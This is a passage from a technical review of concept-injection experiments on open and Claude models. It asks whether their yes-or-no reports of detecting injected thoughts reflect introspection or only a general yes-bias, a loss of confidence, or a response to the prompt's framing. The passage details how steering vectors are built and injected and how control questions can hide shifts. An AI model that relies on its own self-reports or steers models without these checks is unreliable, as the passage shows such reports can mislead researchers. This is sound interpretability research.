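Qwen said "yes" on an average of 0.6% of trials across its 17 other questions with a "no" default, leaving out the one about fruit. Llama averaged 0.1% across 18 questions, leaving out the one about snakes. A rate of 0.1% here means a single "yes" in 750 trials, so these averages rule out a layer or strength at which the model agreed with everything. They also exclude the questions out of the original 20 that a model answered "yes" even without an injection, which were two for Qwen and one for Llama.

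Qwen's answer about fruits may be related to apples, since "apple" was the concept it named in 74.8% of the cases where it claimed a detection but got the concept wrong. An injection that makes apples more prominent could plausibly make Qwen more likely to claim an interest in fruits without making it more likely to say "yes" in general. The fruit question also differs from whether Australia is larger than Asia, because no fact about the world settles it. Whether snakes have eyelids is a factual question, but a confusing one, because snakes have a clear scale over each eye instead of movable lids.

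The injection may not have raised these two rates. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection. If Qwen already claimed an interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, there would be a 77% chance of getting a "no" on that one try. This hardly matters for the questions that stayed near zero under injection. For the two exceptions, fifty unperturbed trials of each would have taken little compute and settled whether the rates rose.

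The control percentages are also not quite comparable to the detection rates. The detection rates count only coherent replies, while the control percentages are out of all 750 trials, including any in which the model produced nonsense. Llama's control also included a strength of 11, at which its replies to the detection question were almost never coherent. The control rates among coherent answers are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows. This can't explain the gap for Llama, because its 0.1% would rise to even its lowest detection rate, 4.3%, only if about one control answer in 40 were coherent. The comparison is also biased the other way, because the control used the concepts that each model detected best, and the detection rates for those would be higher than the averages over all 821.

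The replication also provides some of the internal evidence missing from Lindsey's control. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, a method that reads provisional output probabilities from a model's intermediate layers. On the control questions, injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level in most layers, though injecting at some layers raised it modestly in later ones. On the detection question, the ratio rose far above normal in the middle layers even when the model went on to answer "no". They report this rise as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and a million to a trillion times in another, so its direction is more reliable than its size. A general push toward "yes" or a general loss of confidence should have raised the ratio on both kinds of question.

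Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller Qwen model, where injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions with a strong "no" default. The finding that models keep saying "no" to plain, unrelated questions has therefore held up well, but it doesn't extend to questions that more closely resemble the detection question.

### No detections in 400 trials

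An independent researcher tried and failed to reproduce the main experiment on Llama 3.1 405B. In 400 injection trials, the model never met Lindsey's full standard, which includes naming the right concept. It also raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training.

Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model suggest a simpler explanation. The researcher followed Lindsey in injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model, at layer 84 of 126, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections at layer 30 and the fewest at layer 70. At layer 80, Llama correctly named the concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, with about a 6% chance of none. That chance would be higher if many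 of the replies were incoherent.

The 400 trials also covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", compared with 821 in the larger experiment. Models detect some concepts much more readily than others, and if these two were hard to detect, repeating trials with the same vectors would help little. The injection strengths may also have been a problem. For "all caps", replies below a strength of about 11 were coherent but did not mention the concept, and above that the model named it amid nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald also saw Llama's replies become incoherent at about 11, although the two scales may not match. The researcher had rounded the model's weights to 8-bit numbers to fit it on rented hardware, and could not rule out that this had interfered with the injections.

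The failure shows that the effect in Llama is easy to miss and that copying the relative depth that worked for Claude is a poor way to look for it. It is much weaker evidence that only Anthropic's models can do the task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found the same basic pattern of detections with very few false alarms in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama model and in Qwen3-32B.

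## Can a control question keep answering "no" and still hide a shift?

A model can answer "no" to a control question on every trial even though the injection has moved it a long way toward "yes". In the made-up example from earlier, a push of 5 logits moved the detection question from −4 to +1 and raised the chance of a "yes" from 1.8% to 73%. The same push moved the firm "no" control from −10 to −5, which left the chance of a "yes" at only 0.7%. An experimenter who counts answers would see a large effect on the detection question and none on the control. This is a floor effect, in which the control's rate of "yes" starts so close to zero that a real shift hardly changes it.

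### How much a firm "no" can hide

The floor comes from the S-shaped curve that turns logits into probabilities. If the probability of "yes" is P, a small shift in the logit gap changes it by about P(1 − P) per logit. The change is 25 percentage points per logit when the gap is zero, 1.8 points at −4 and less than 0.005 points at −10. Raising the "yes" rate to 5% therefore takes a shift of about 1 logit for the detection question, which starts near −4, and about 7 for the control, which starts near −10.

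Running more trials may not reveal the shift. With the control at −5 logits, an experimenter would need about 450 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". With 50 trials, there is a 71% chance of seeing none. If the experimenter records only the model's top-scoring answer, no number of trials will reveal the shift. Any push between 4 and 10 logits will then change the detection answer to "yes" while the control answer stays "no".

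Sampling settings can hide much larger shifts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which widens every gap by a factor of 1/0.7. They also used a "top-p" of 0.8, which keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to 80% and discards the rest. If "no" alone has 80%, the model cannot say "yes". Assuming that replies begin with "yes" or "no", this holds until the gap rises above about −1. A control that started at −10 could therefore move by 9 logits without producing a single "yes" in their 750 trials per question. This makes their near-zero control rates and lack of false alarms weaker evidence than that many trials would normally provide.

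Large shifts with few changed answers occur in practice. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that steered models as they answered "yes" or "no" to whether something was correct. Raising the dose from lowest to highest moved the gap by about 4.8 logits, but the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. If all the verdicts had been undecided to begin with, a shift of that size would have taken the sampled share from about 8% to 92%. Most verdicts must have started with a gap too far from zero to flip.

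A shift of similar size was much easier to see in the Qwen experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, because the question started closer to zero logits. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might introspect, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports this as a shift of 4.4 logits. The firm "no" controls moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a control starting at −10 logits could rise by 3.8 logits and stay within that limit.

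Their undecided controls are more informative because the probability of "yes" starts well above zero. A general push of 4.4 logits would take an undecided question from 50% to about 99%, but these questions moved by at most 8 points, or about a third of a logit. That is decent evidence against a general push that large, although the 50% is an average over six questions, and the model may have been fairly sure of its answer to some of them. However, a third group of controls, which invite a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by as much as 25.8 points. Under several prompts, they moved more than the detection question did.

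### Measuring the gap, and what it leaves out

One remedy is to measure the yes-no logit difference directly. Sridharan argues for comparing how far each question's difference moves from its own unperturbed value, so that a push of 5 logits shows up as 5 on both questions. This also takes much less computation than sampling, because a single run of the model gives the exact difference, while estimating a tiny probability from sampled answers can take thousands of replies.

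But the model's answers are also a result, because people who rely on a model's reports about itself read its words. A model whose gap on the detection question has risen from −10 to −5 still answers "no", so it has not reported any change. Equal shifts in logits also don't necessarily mean equal disturbances. We would expect equal shifts if an injection added a constant to every gap, but that is exactly true only of an injection just before the final step.

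*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the failed replication in the previous section, argues that sampling full replies and requiring the right concept avoids confusing detection with a generic lean toward "yes". This is partly right, because the standard gives no credit for a shift too small to change the answer. But once the shift is large enough to produce a "yes", ordinary steering can make the model name the concept without detecting the shift.

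### Two curves that rise together

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* credits Victor Godet with showing that detection and control questions can shift alike. In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Godet compared the gaps directly. He told the model that it was being tested for sensitivity to its own activations, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" His vector was the difference in activations between a greeting in capital letters and the same greeting in ordinary type. He added it at the last token of the prompt and varied the layer and strength. He mainly used Mistral 22B, but also tried smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

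Without an injection, the model always answered "no". As the injection strength increased, the model's gap moved toward "yes" on both the detection question and the control, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the detection question and still answered "no" to the control. An experimenter who tested only that strength and only counted answers would have reported that the model detected the injection and that the control was unaffected. Stronger injections sometimes produced a "yes" to the control as well. The gaps on the two questions also changed in similar ways when Godet changed the layer. He concluded that the apparent introspection in these models was noise that affected every yes-or-no question.

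He shows this with curves rather than statistics, for one control question and mostly one vector, and says it has no bearing on larger models. A reader repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using concept vectors like Lindsey's. With some concepts the detection and control curves rose together, and with others they separated. Injecting "logic" into the 27B model at a strength of 2 changed the detection answer to "yes" while the control fell below its normal value. Neither a general push toward "yes" nor a loss of confidence could cause both changes. The reader chose the examples, so they don't show how common such separation is, but it seemed to happen more often in the larger model.

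### A high accuracy explained by the control

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, originally reported that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched Claude's 20% success rate on Lindsey's test. Llama's 20% came from the best setting in a sweep over layers and strengths, and the average over all settings was 3.3%. In a March 2026 revision, they added a control and became much more sceptical of the yes-or-no format.

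The revised test tells the model that a thought may or may not appear at "Sentence 1" and asks whether it detected one. Without an injection, the average gap was −3.96 logits, or a 1.9% chance of "yes". After adjusting for this baseline, Hahami and colleagues obtained an apparent accuracy of up to 97.3%. The adjustment matters because a gap can rise well above −3.96 and still leave "no" more likely. The largest average shift among their examples was 3.19 logits, which brings the gap to −0.77. At that gap, the model would say "yes" about a third of the time if its answers were sampled, but would still say "no" every time if it always gave its top answer.

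They then applied the same injections while asking factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. Across injection settings, the shifts on the detection and control questions correlated at 0.999, and the net signal (the detection shift minus the control shift) averaged −0.01 ± 0.03 logits. Both figures are needed to show that the shifts match. The correlation would be just as high if the detection question always moved 3 logits further than the control, but the net signal would then be 3 logits. The shift common to both kinds of question therefore explains all of the apparent 97.3% detection accuracy.

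Injections at late layers moved the answers to both questions toward "no". Loss of confidence cannot explain this, because it would not move a gap of −3.96 further from zero. A push that changes direction with the layer would fit this result, so "a lean toward yes" describes the effect of injections on this model too narrowly.

Hahami and colleagues do not report the control's default. If it was far below −3.96, equal shifts point to a push, since compression would have moved the control more. If the two defaults were similar, a push and compression would look the same wherever the shift was toward "yes". A low default could also hide the shift from a count of answers. A control that started at −10 and rose by 3.19 logits would produce a "yes" about once in 900 trials, so this Llama model could have done as well on Lindsey's control as Claude Opus 4.1 did.

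### Two readings of the same figures

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, published by the same three researchers in July 2026, interprets this control in two incompatible ways. The main text covers 40 combinations of layer and strength and measures how far each question shifts from its unperturbed gap. All the points lie on the line where the detection and control shifts are equal. The correlation is again 0.999, and the net signal is −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. These figures match the earlier ones after rounding, so they probably come from the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The main text concludes that a general shift toward "yes" explains the whole effect.

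Appendix B, discussed earlier, gives the same figures but concludes that the model's "yes" answers "reflect genuine sensitivity to the injected activation pattern". It lists different layers and strengths, and presents −0.006 as the average score on the control question. Two different sets of conditions are unlikely to have produced identical figures to three decimal places, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The main text's version is more plausible because it agrees with the earlier paper. It also makes better sense of −0.006, which as a net signal means only that the two questions moved about equally, whereas as an average control score it would mean that the model had lost its confidence in basic arithmetic.

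Only the main text's conclusion follows from these results. If the model were detecting the injection, its gap on the detection question should move while its gap on the control stays the same. A correlation of 0.999 means that the control gap moved whenever the detection gap did. Because correlation ignores size, the appendix could still be right if the control gap had moved only slightly, such as a hundredth of a logit for every logit on the detection question. The main text rules this out by showing that the two shifts were equal in size.

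*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also states that the large Claude models did not have this problem. The evidence is Lindsey's count of "yes" answers, which cannot show whether the gap moved below the floor.

### What the logit lens shows in larger models

The best evidence against a shared shift comes from the logit lens, which Lederman and Mahowald used on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They applied the model's final normalisation and output weights to the activations after each layer. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of its different spellings, including Chinese equivalents for Qwen, and then divided the total for "yes" by the total for "no". The natural logarithm of this ratio is the yes-no gap at that layer, so a shift in the gap is measurable even when the model firmly answers "no".

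As the previous section described, injection raised this ratio on the detection question but mostly not on the controls, unlike in the experiments by Godet and by Hahami and colleagues, where the controls moved too. The rise is substantial even by the smaller of their two figures, which corresponds to a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. The larger corresponds to a shift of 14 to 28.

Trial selection probably doesn't account for the contrast. The detection readings excluded trials that ended in "yes", which should make the rise look smaller. The control used the ten concepts that each model had detected most often, while the detection readings used Lindsey's 50. If the vectors for those ten also pushed hardest toward "yes", the control should have risen more, not less.

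The evidence from the middle layers is less certain, because the output weights are meant for the last layer's activations. A high score for "yes" halfway through the model may not be the beginning of an answer. In both models the ratio dropped again in the late layers. Godet measured only the final output, as did Hahami and colleagues, and a gap between the two questions might be much smaller there. The logit lens readings extend to the last layer, so comparing the final shifts on both questions would need no new runs.

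Because the control questions came without the story about injected thoughts, the result also leaves open a push that depends on that story.

### Why might the results differ?

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Models | Tokens that receive the vector | Measurement | Shift on firm "no" controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introspection or confusion?* | Mistral 22B and smaller | Last token of the prompt | Final logits | Similar to the detection question |
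| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Apparently all tokens | Final logits | Equal to the detection question |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | From just before the question onward | Logit lens | Mostly none, or toward "no" |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An earlier turn only | Final probabilities | Under 0.2 percentage points |

Model size only partly predicts whether the shifts match. They match in small models and separate in the two largest, but size doesn't predict the outcome well in between, and across Sridharan's 14 open models the larger ones were not reliably more selective. Some information about an injection can also reach a small model's answers even when the yes-or-no question doesn't reveal it. Hahami and colleagues found that the same 8B Llama could identify the perturbed sentence out of ten far more often than chance.

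The choice of injection layer can't be the main reason the shifts matched in Llama 8B. A late injection could produce a match because it leaves little computation in which the question can make a difference. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports matching shifts at every layer tested, including layer 0, where almost all of the model's processing comes after the injection.

The position of the injection better explains some of the results. Godet added his vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer, so the vector could directly affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected only into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before asking the question. The paper's first author, writing online as Vogel, thinks this greatly reduces noise and "logit smearing". But position alone doesn't explain the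 disagreement, because Lederman and Mahowald's injection also covered the last token, and the answers to their control questions still did not shift toward "yes".

The wording of the prompt has a large effect even when nothing else changes. The same injection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% with the explanatory document, but only from 0.8% to 4.8% with meaningless filler of the same length. Both prompts started from the same rate, so a floor effect can't explain the difference. With no document, "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A model could therefore show no specific effect with a short prompt like Godet's, yet show one with a different prompt.

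Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. The most useful comparison would give Llama 8B and Llama 405B the same prompts and injection positions, then measure the final gap on both questions. If the shifts on the two questions still matched in the small model and differed in the large one, size would be a much more convincing explanation.

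## Do perturbations push answers toward yes or weaken whatever answer came first?

A push toward "yes" and a loss of confidence both make "yes" more likely on questions the model firmly answers "no", so those controls can't distinguish the two. Questions it firmly answers "yes" can. If the question is whether the Earth is round, a push raises the probability of "yes", while a loss of confidence lowers it.

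Sridharan ran this inversion test in *Introspection or entropy?* and also reversed the detection question to "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A model that detects an injection should move toward "no" on this version. The table shows which way each effect alone would move the answers to four of the questions.

| Question | Expected default | Push toward "yes" | Loss of confidence | Detection |
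|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | No | Toward yes | Toward yes | Toward yes |
| Is the Earth flat? | No | Toward yes | Toward yes | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Yes | Toward yes | Toward no | Toward no |
| Is the Earth round? | Yes | Toward yes | Toward no | No change |

The test only works if the model's default answers are what the experimenter expects. Its answer about the shape of the Earth is predictable, but the question about the control trial is odd, and most models lean toward "no" on odd yes-or-no questions. A model could easily answer "no" both to whether it detected a thought and to whether the trial was a control. Loss of confidence would then produce more "yes" answers to both questions.

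### Fourteen open models

Sridharan injected 50 concepts into 14 models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo), at seven layers and five strengths, and measured the yes-no logit difference each time. The main score is the shift on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Is the Earth flat?". It averaged +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163, so on average the injections moved the detection question no further than the factual ones.

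Individual models scored far from that average. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. With scores this far apart, the interval is much too narrow for claims about open models in general. It must have been calculated as if many results from the same model were independent. If the 14 models are the sample, those four scores alone imply an interval of at least about ±1 logit, so the average effect could be sizeable in either direction.

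The scores are also hard to interpret individually, because subtracting the control's shift removes a loss of confidence only when the two questions have the same default gap. In Qwen-32B, the gap started at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual controls. Injection raised these by 0.72 and 3.55 logits, which gives the score of −2.83. The control kept about 60% of its original gap, and if the detection question had done the same, its gap would have risen by 0.96 logits, close to the observed 0.72. Nearly all of the −2.83 therefore comes from the control's firmer initial "no". Only about −0.2 is specific to the detection question, so the score is weaker evidence that the model detects nothing than its size suggests. The comparison is fairer for Qwen-14B, whose default gaps are both around −25, and its score is −0.35.

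Loss of confidence could also explain the large positive scores. If Qwen-1.7B was firmer by default about the detection question than about the factual ones, losing confidence would give it a positive score without any detection. Researchers should check its default answers before treating +4.14 as a sign of introspection in a very small model.

The inversion test also gave mixed results. Sridharan singles out the models below, listed with the direction in which injection moved answers to each kind of inverted question.

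| Model | "Was this a control trial?" | Factual questions with the answer "yes" | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-235B | Toward no | Toward no | Loss of confidence, perhaps with detection |
| Gemma-1B | Toward yes | Toward yes | Push toward "yes" |
| Mistral-123B | Toward no | Toward yes | Push, plus something specific to the detection question |
| Qwen-14B | Strongly toward yes | Toward no | Loss of confidence, if its default on the first question was "no" |

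Factual questions in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B also moved strongly toward "no". A general push toward "yes" can't explain that, so at least some models do lose confidence. But lost confidence can't be the only effect in every model, because Mistral-123B became surer of obvious facts. Injection also moved Mistral-123B's answers to the detection question in the opposite direction from its answers to the factual questions, as real detection would. Sridharan suspects that the wording about control trials and injections confuses models in different ways, which is plausible and would also explain the Mistral-123B result.

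### Does the starting point really predict the shift?

Sridharan finds a much clearer pattern by pooling results across models and question types. In the plot that *Introspection or entropy?* relies on most, each point shows a question's gap before injection and its average shift afterwards. The questions with the firmest "no" rose the most. When the inverted questions were added, those with the firmest "yes" fell the most. Sridharan concludes that injection mainly shrinks the gap toward zero.

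Medical researchers distrust plots of this kind. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that a change is always correlated with the starting value, usually negatively. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest initial pressure improved the most, and people concluded that the drugs worked better for them. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. Blood pressure varies from day to day and the readings are imperfect, so an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a lower one even if the drug does nothing.

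The arithmetic alone can produce a strong correlation. The starting value appears in both quantities, once by itself and once with a minus sign inside the change. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which deals with the same problem in studies of patients' recovery, gives the general formula. When the values are equally spread out before and after, it reduces to

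correlation of change with starting value = −√((1 − r)/2)

where *r* is the correlation between the values before and after. If *r* is 0.5, the change correlates at −0.5 with the starting value, although the values have not moved closer together at all. If *r* is zero, the figure is −0.71.

Part of this doesn't apply to language models, because a model's gap on a given prompt is the same on every run. Sridharan's starting values therefore contain no measurement error of the kind that distorted the drug trials, and the slope of the gap after injection against the gap before it is a fair estimate of *k*, the fraction of the original lead that remains.

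But *k* can also be low when the model is still confident. Suppose a question's gap starts at −10, and half of the injections leave it there while the other half move it to +10. The average gap is now zero, which looks like a complete loss of confidence, but the model is as confident as before on every run and wrong on half of them. Sridharan's plot can't rule this out, because each question's shift is an average over many concepts, layers and strengths. "Scrambling" would describe this better than "confusion" or "uncertainty", and it would need a different explanation.

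Two more statistics from the same data would settle the matter. The first is the average absolute gap after injection, which shrinks if the model loses confidence and stays the same if injection scrambles its answers. The second is the standard deviation of the gaps across questions, calculated separately for each injection. In the simple model *g*′ = *k*·*g* + *b*, injection multiplies this standard deviation by exactly *k*, whatever the push *b*. Random scatter increases the standard deviation after injection, so the ratio of its values after and before tends to overestimate *k*.

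The factual questions in the inversion test avoid most of this selection problem because Sridharan chose them by their correct answer, not by their measured gap. If "Is the Earth round?" and seven similar questions move toward "no" together, selecting extreme readings can't explain the shift. The mixed results by model are therefore better evidence than the tidy plot, and they support loss of confidence in several models but not all.

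### A push and a weakening in the same experiment

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, measured both effects in a task unrelated to introspection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, judged photographs of buildings after earthquakes as green (safe), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe). "Red" corresponds to "yes" here. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. The unperturbed model called 10 of those red and none of the others.

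Zhou then made a "fear" vector from the difference between the model's activations on frightening photographs and on neutral ones, after filtering out images of disasters and damaged buildings. With this vector added, the model labeled 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings "red", and 10 of the 28 other buildings. The criterion *c*, which measures bias against answering "red", fell from 1.354 to −0.161, while sensitivity, *d′*, fell from 1.521 to 1.028. Subtracting the vector eliminated "red" verdicts, as expected if the vector pushes answers toward "red".

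A random vector of the same length as the fear vector reduced sensitivity by 0.599, slightly more than fear did, but moved the criterion by only 0.450. A "happiness" vector added at the same relative strength changed the verdict on unsafe buildings by about one case. The push toward "red" therefore depended on the vector's direction, while the loss of sensitivity seems to result from any perturbation that large. This suggests that concept injection studies could also use random vectors to measure the effect of disruption alone, and comparisons between concepts to find which directions push answers one way.

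The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for a shift in criterion. There were no false alarms among 28 buildings before steering, so the starting *d′* of 1.521 depends on the usual correction for a rate of zero. A true false-alarm rate of 10% would also be compatible with zero in 28, and the starting *d′* would then have been about 0.7. The random vector produced only two false alarms. Zhou also lowered the threshold on the unperturbed model's probabilities until it called 38 buildings red, as many as the steered model did. Its sensitivity at that point was 0.529, well below the steered model's 1.027. Whether steering with fear reduced or increased sensitivity therefore depends on which threshold is used for the unperturbed model.

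A change in criterion also doesn't show that the model became readier to say "red" at the moment of answering. In the pipeline's first stage, the model describes the damage in words. In the second, it reads that description and chooses a colour. Steering only the first stage produced 94% of the increase in correct "red" verdicts, and steering only the second produced about 6%. The vector therefore changed the verdicts mostly by changing the descriptions. In a yes-or-no test of introspection, a push toward yes could likewise arise long before the model chooses between the two words.

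### When the vector is gone before the question

In Sridharan's experiments the vector is still active while the model answers, and this might be why the answer weakens, either through normalisation alone or because the vector excites the entropy neurons described earlier. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, switching off the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by more than 3% but changed its prediction error by only 0.1%. It is not known whether concept vectors excite such neurons, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports cases in which activating one more strongly lowered entropy instead of raising it.

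Lederman and Mahowald's experiments make this an unlikely explanation for the detection rates of the largest open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they stopped one set of injections at the end of the user's turn, before Qwen3-235B began to reply. The model claimed detection about as often as when the injection continued. It mentioned the injected concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Keeping the vector active during the reply therefore helps the model name the concept but has little effect on whether it says "yes". Their logit lens readings also count against compression, because in most layers injection left firm "no" answers to control questions at their normal level or moved them further toward "no". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the revised paper by Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), late injections into Llama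 8B likewise lowered both detection and control gaps by about 0.4 logits.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the vector from the answer more completely by removing the vector before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the question. Their four groups of control questions also cover the whole range of default answers: questions with a firm "no", questions with a firm "yes", questions on which the model is undecided, and confusing questions, whose correct answer is "no" but which invite a common mistake.

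They don't calculate how a general effect as large as their main result would change these controls, but their figures are enough to do so. With the document about introspection in the prompt, "yes" answers to the detection question rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, or from −4.82 to −0.41 logits. To produce this rise, a push would have to add 4.4 logits, and compression would have to leave only 8.5% of the original gap (*k* = 0.085). The table shows what each would do if it acted equally on every question, assuming that the firm controls start at −10 and +10 logits.

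| Question | Change in "yes" from a push of 4.4 | Change from compression to 8.5% | Largest measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm "no" | +0.4 points | +30 points | Under 0.2 points |
| Firm "yes" | Almost none | −30 points | Under 0.2 points |
| Undecided, starting at 50% | +49 points | None | 8.0 points |
| Detection question | +39.1 points | +39.1 points | 39.1 points |

The results on undecided questions are strong evidence against a push toward yes, and those on firm questions are strong evidence against compression. The case against compression hardly depends on the assumed starting points. With *k* at 0.085, a firm "no" control would have to start at about −73 logits to shift by less than 0.2 points. Combining a push with compression fits slightly better. The undecided questions allow a push of up to about 0.3 logits, but *k* would still have to be about 0.15, and the firm controls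 would have to start below −43 logits. Even the very firm Qwen-14B started at only about −25 in Sridharan's experiment.

These calculations use averages, which could hide shifts in opposite directions. The 39.9% is an average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. Suppose that 40% of the vectors made a "yes" almost certain and the rest did nothing. If the successful vectors worked by a general push toward "yes", they would also have taken the undecided questions to nearly 100%, raising the average by about 20 points. The measured change was at most 8 points, so the other vectors would have had to push the same questions down by a similar amount, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The average might also hide confident answers to some of the "undecided" questions. But if the model gave "yes" a 99% probability on half of them and 1% on the rest, a push of 4.4 logits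 would still raise the average by about 23 points.

The undecided questions can probably reveal a push toward "yes" when one exists. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also made a vector from a version of the model whose fine-tuning had made it broadly misbehave. Injecting that vector raised "yes" by an average of 16.6 points on the undecided questions, compared with 2.0 on the detection questions, and they sensibly did not call this detection. Random vectors as long as the concept vectors raised "yes" on the detection questions by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. On one prompt the random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, but the concepts raised it by 45.1. Disruption by a vector of that length is therefore not enough to explain the effect of the concepts.

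The confusing questions are harder to dismiss, since they moved by as much as 25.8 points. A moderate loss of confidence would produce roughly this pattern, because it would leave undecided answers unchanged, be too small to detect on firm ones, and show up where the model has a weak opinion. But the group has only four questions, so one complete reversal alone would move the average by 25 points.

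Some loss of confidence may well be part of the effect. If the firm "no" controls started at −10 logits, their shift of under 0.2 percentage points allows *k* to be as low as 0.62. That much compression would raise "yes" answers to the detection question from 0.8% to about 5%, leaving 2.6 of the 4.4 logits unexplained. If the controls started at −15, *k* could be as low as 0.41, leaving 1.6 logits unexplained. A general loss of confidence could therefore account for a good part of the movement in logits, but for only a minority of the "yes" answers. The rest is specific to the detection question and may or may not be introspection.

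### Detection questions and controls that start at "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald accidentally included a small inversion test. They meant all 20 of their controls to have the default answer "no", but Qwen3-235B answered "yes" when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy a diamond. Llama 3.1 405B also answered "yes" to the diamond question. Under injection, Qwen's rate of "yes" answers fell to 54.0% on the memory question and 51.5% on the diamond question, and Llama's fell to 30.1%.

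A push toward "yes" would not lower these rates, and Qwen's figures are close to the 50% that a complete loss of confidence would give. Llama's rate is too low for loss of confidence alone, although incoherent replies, which count as not saying "yes", may explain that. But Lederman and Mahowald sampled each unperturbed answer only once, which is also the problem with Qwen's answers about fruit. These questions stand out from the 20 only because that one answer was "yes", just as the patients in the drug trials stood out because their first readings were high. Qwen's rate might already have been 54% before injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put the question about previous conversations in their confusing group, which fits a weak default. And if injection had reduced a near-certain "yes" to 54%, the same loss of confidence should have produced many "yes" answers to the firm "no" questions,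 where there were almost none.

A model can already answer "yes" to the detection question before any perturbation. The clearest example is Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' smaller replication on Llama-3.3-70B. Without a document in the prompt, injection raised "yes" by 50.5 points. With the document about introspection, the model claimed to detect an injection 97% of the time when there was none. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates with and without an injection, was 37.9%. These figures imply that it said "yes" about 73% of the time with an injection, so the injection made it less likely to report one.

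Loss of confidence would cause that fall, but a push toward "yes" or detection would not. It would also explain most of the rise without the document, though not quite all of it, because losing confidence can't raise "yes" above 50%. A loss of confidence this large, if it affected all questions equally, should have shown up on the ordinary controls, but their balanced accuracy stayed near 50%, as it would if injection hardly changed the answers. However, a model could plausibly lose confidence in what it says about its own internal state while remaining sure that the Earth is round, and factual controls would not reveal that. The exact percentages may not hold up, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used only three versions of each vector for this model.

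## How closely must a control question resemble the question under test?

The detection question is asked within a story about a researcher who can inject thoughts into the model's mind, and most of the controls so far leave that story out. An injection could make a model more likely to go along with the story, and so to claim a detection, without making it more likely to agree that Australia is larger than Asia. Questions about unrelated facts can therefore rule out only a general bias toward "yes" on every question, not a framing-specific bias that appears only within the story. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own controls, since the injections may disturb answers to introspection-like questions more than answers to factual ones.

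Factual control questions, however many are asked, can fail to reveal that a model reports injected thoughts when there are none. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that read images as well as text. They showed each model a picture, told it that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. Google's Gemma-3-27B did best. It reported 44.7% of injections when the picture was plain gray, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Under injection, it also never answered "yes" to any of 100 factual questions whose correct answer was "no". But with a reworded introduction and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects. It named associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for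 a dog.

Trials without an injection do catch that error, but not a bias that appears only under injection. Gemma may have a mild bias of this kind about pictures. Asked whether a photograph contained some absent object, it said "yes" 7% of the time without an injection and 12–19% with one. An unrelated concept or a random vector had a similar effect. (The factual questions may have stayed at zero only because their "no" was firmer.)

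Shiller (2025), in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, raises the same worry about Lindsey's experiment: Claude might be "simply disposed to go along with the metacognitive framing offered in the prompt" ("metacognitive" means concerned with one's own thinking). Shiller proposes comparing the detection question with questions that let the model bring up the concept without discussing its internal states. In his invented example, a model steered toward "tomato" is asked for its favorite painting and picks Warhol's soup cans. If the concept came up just as readily in answers to such questions, its appearance after the detection question would be little evidence that the model had detected it.

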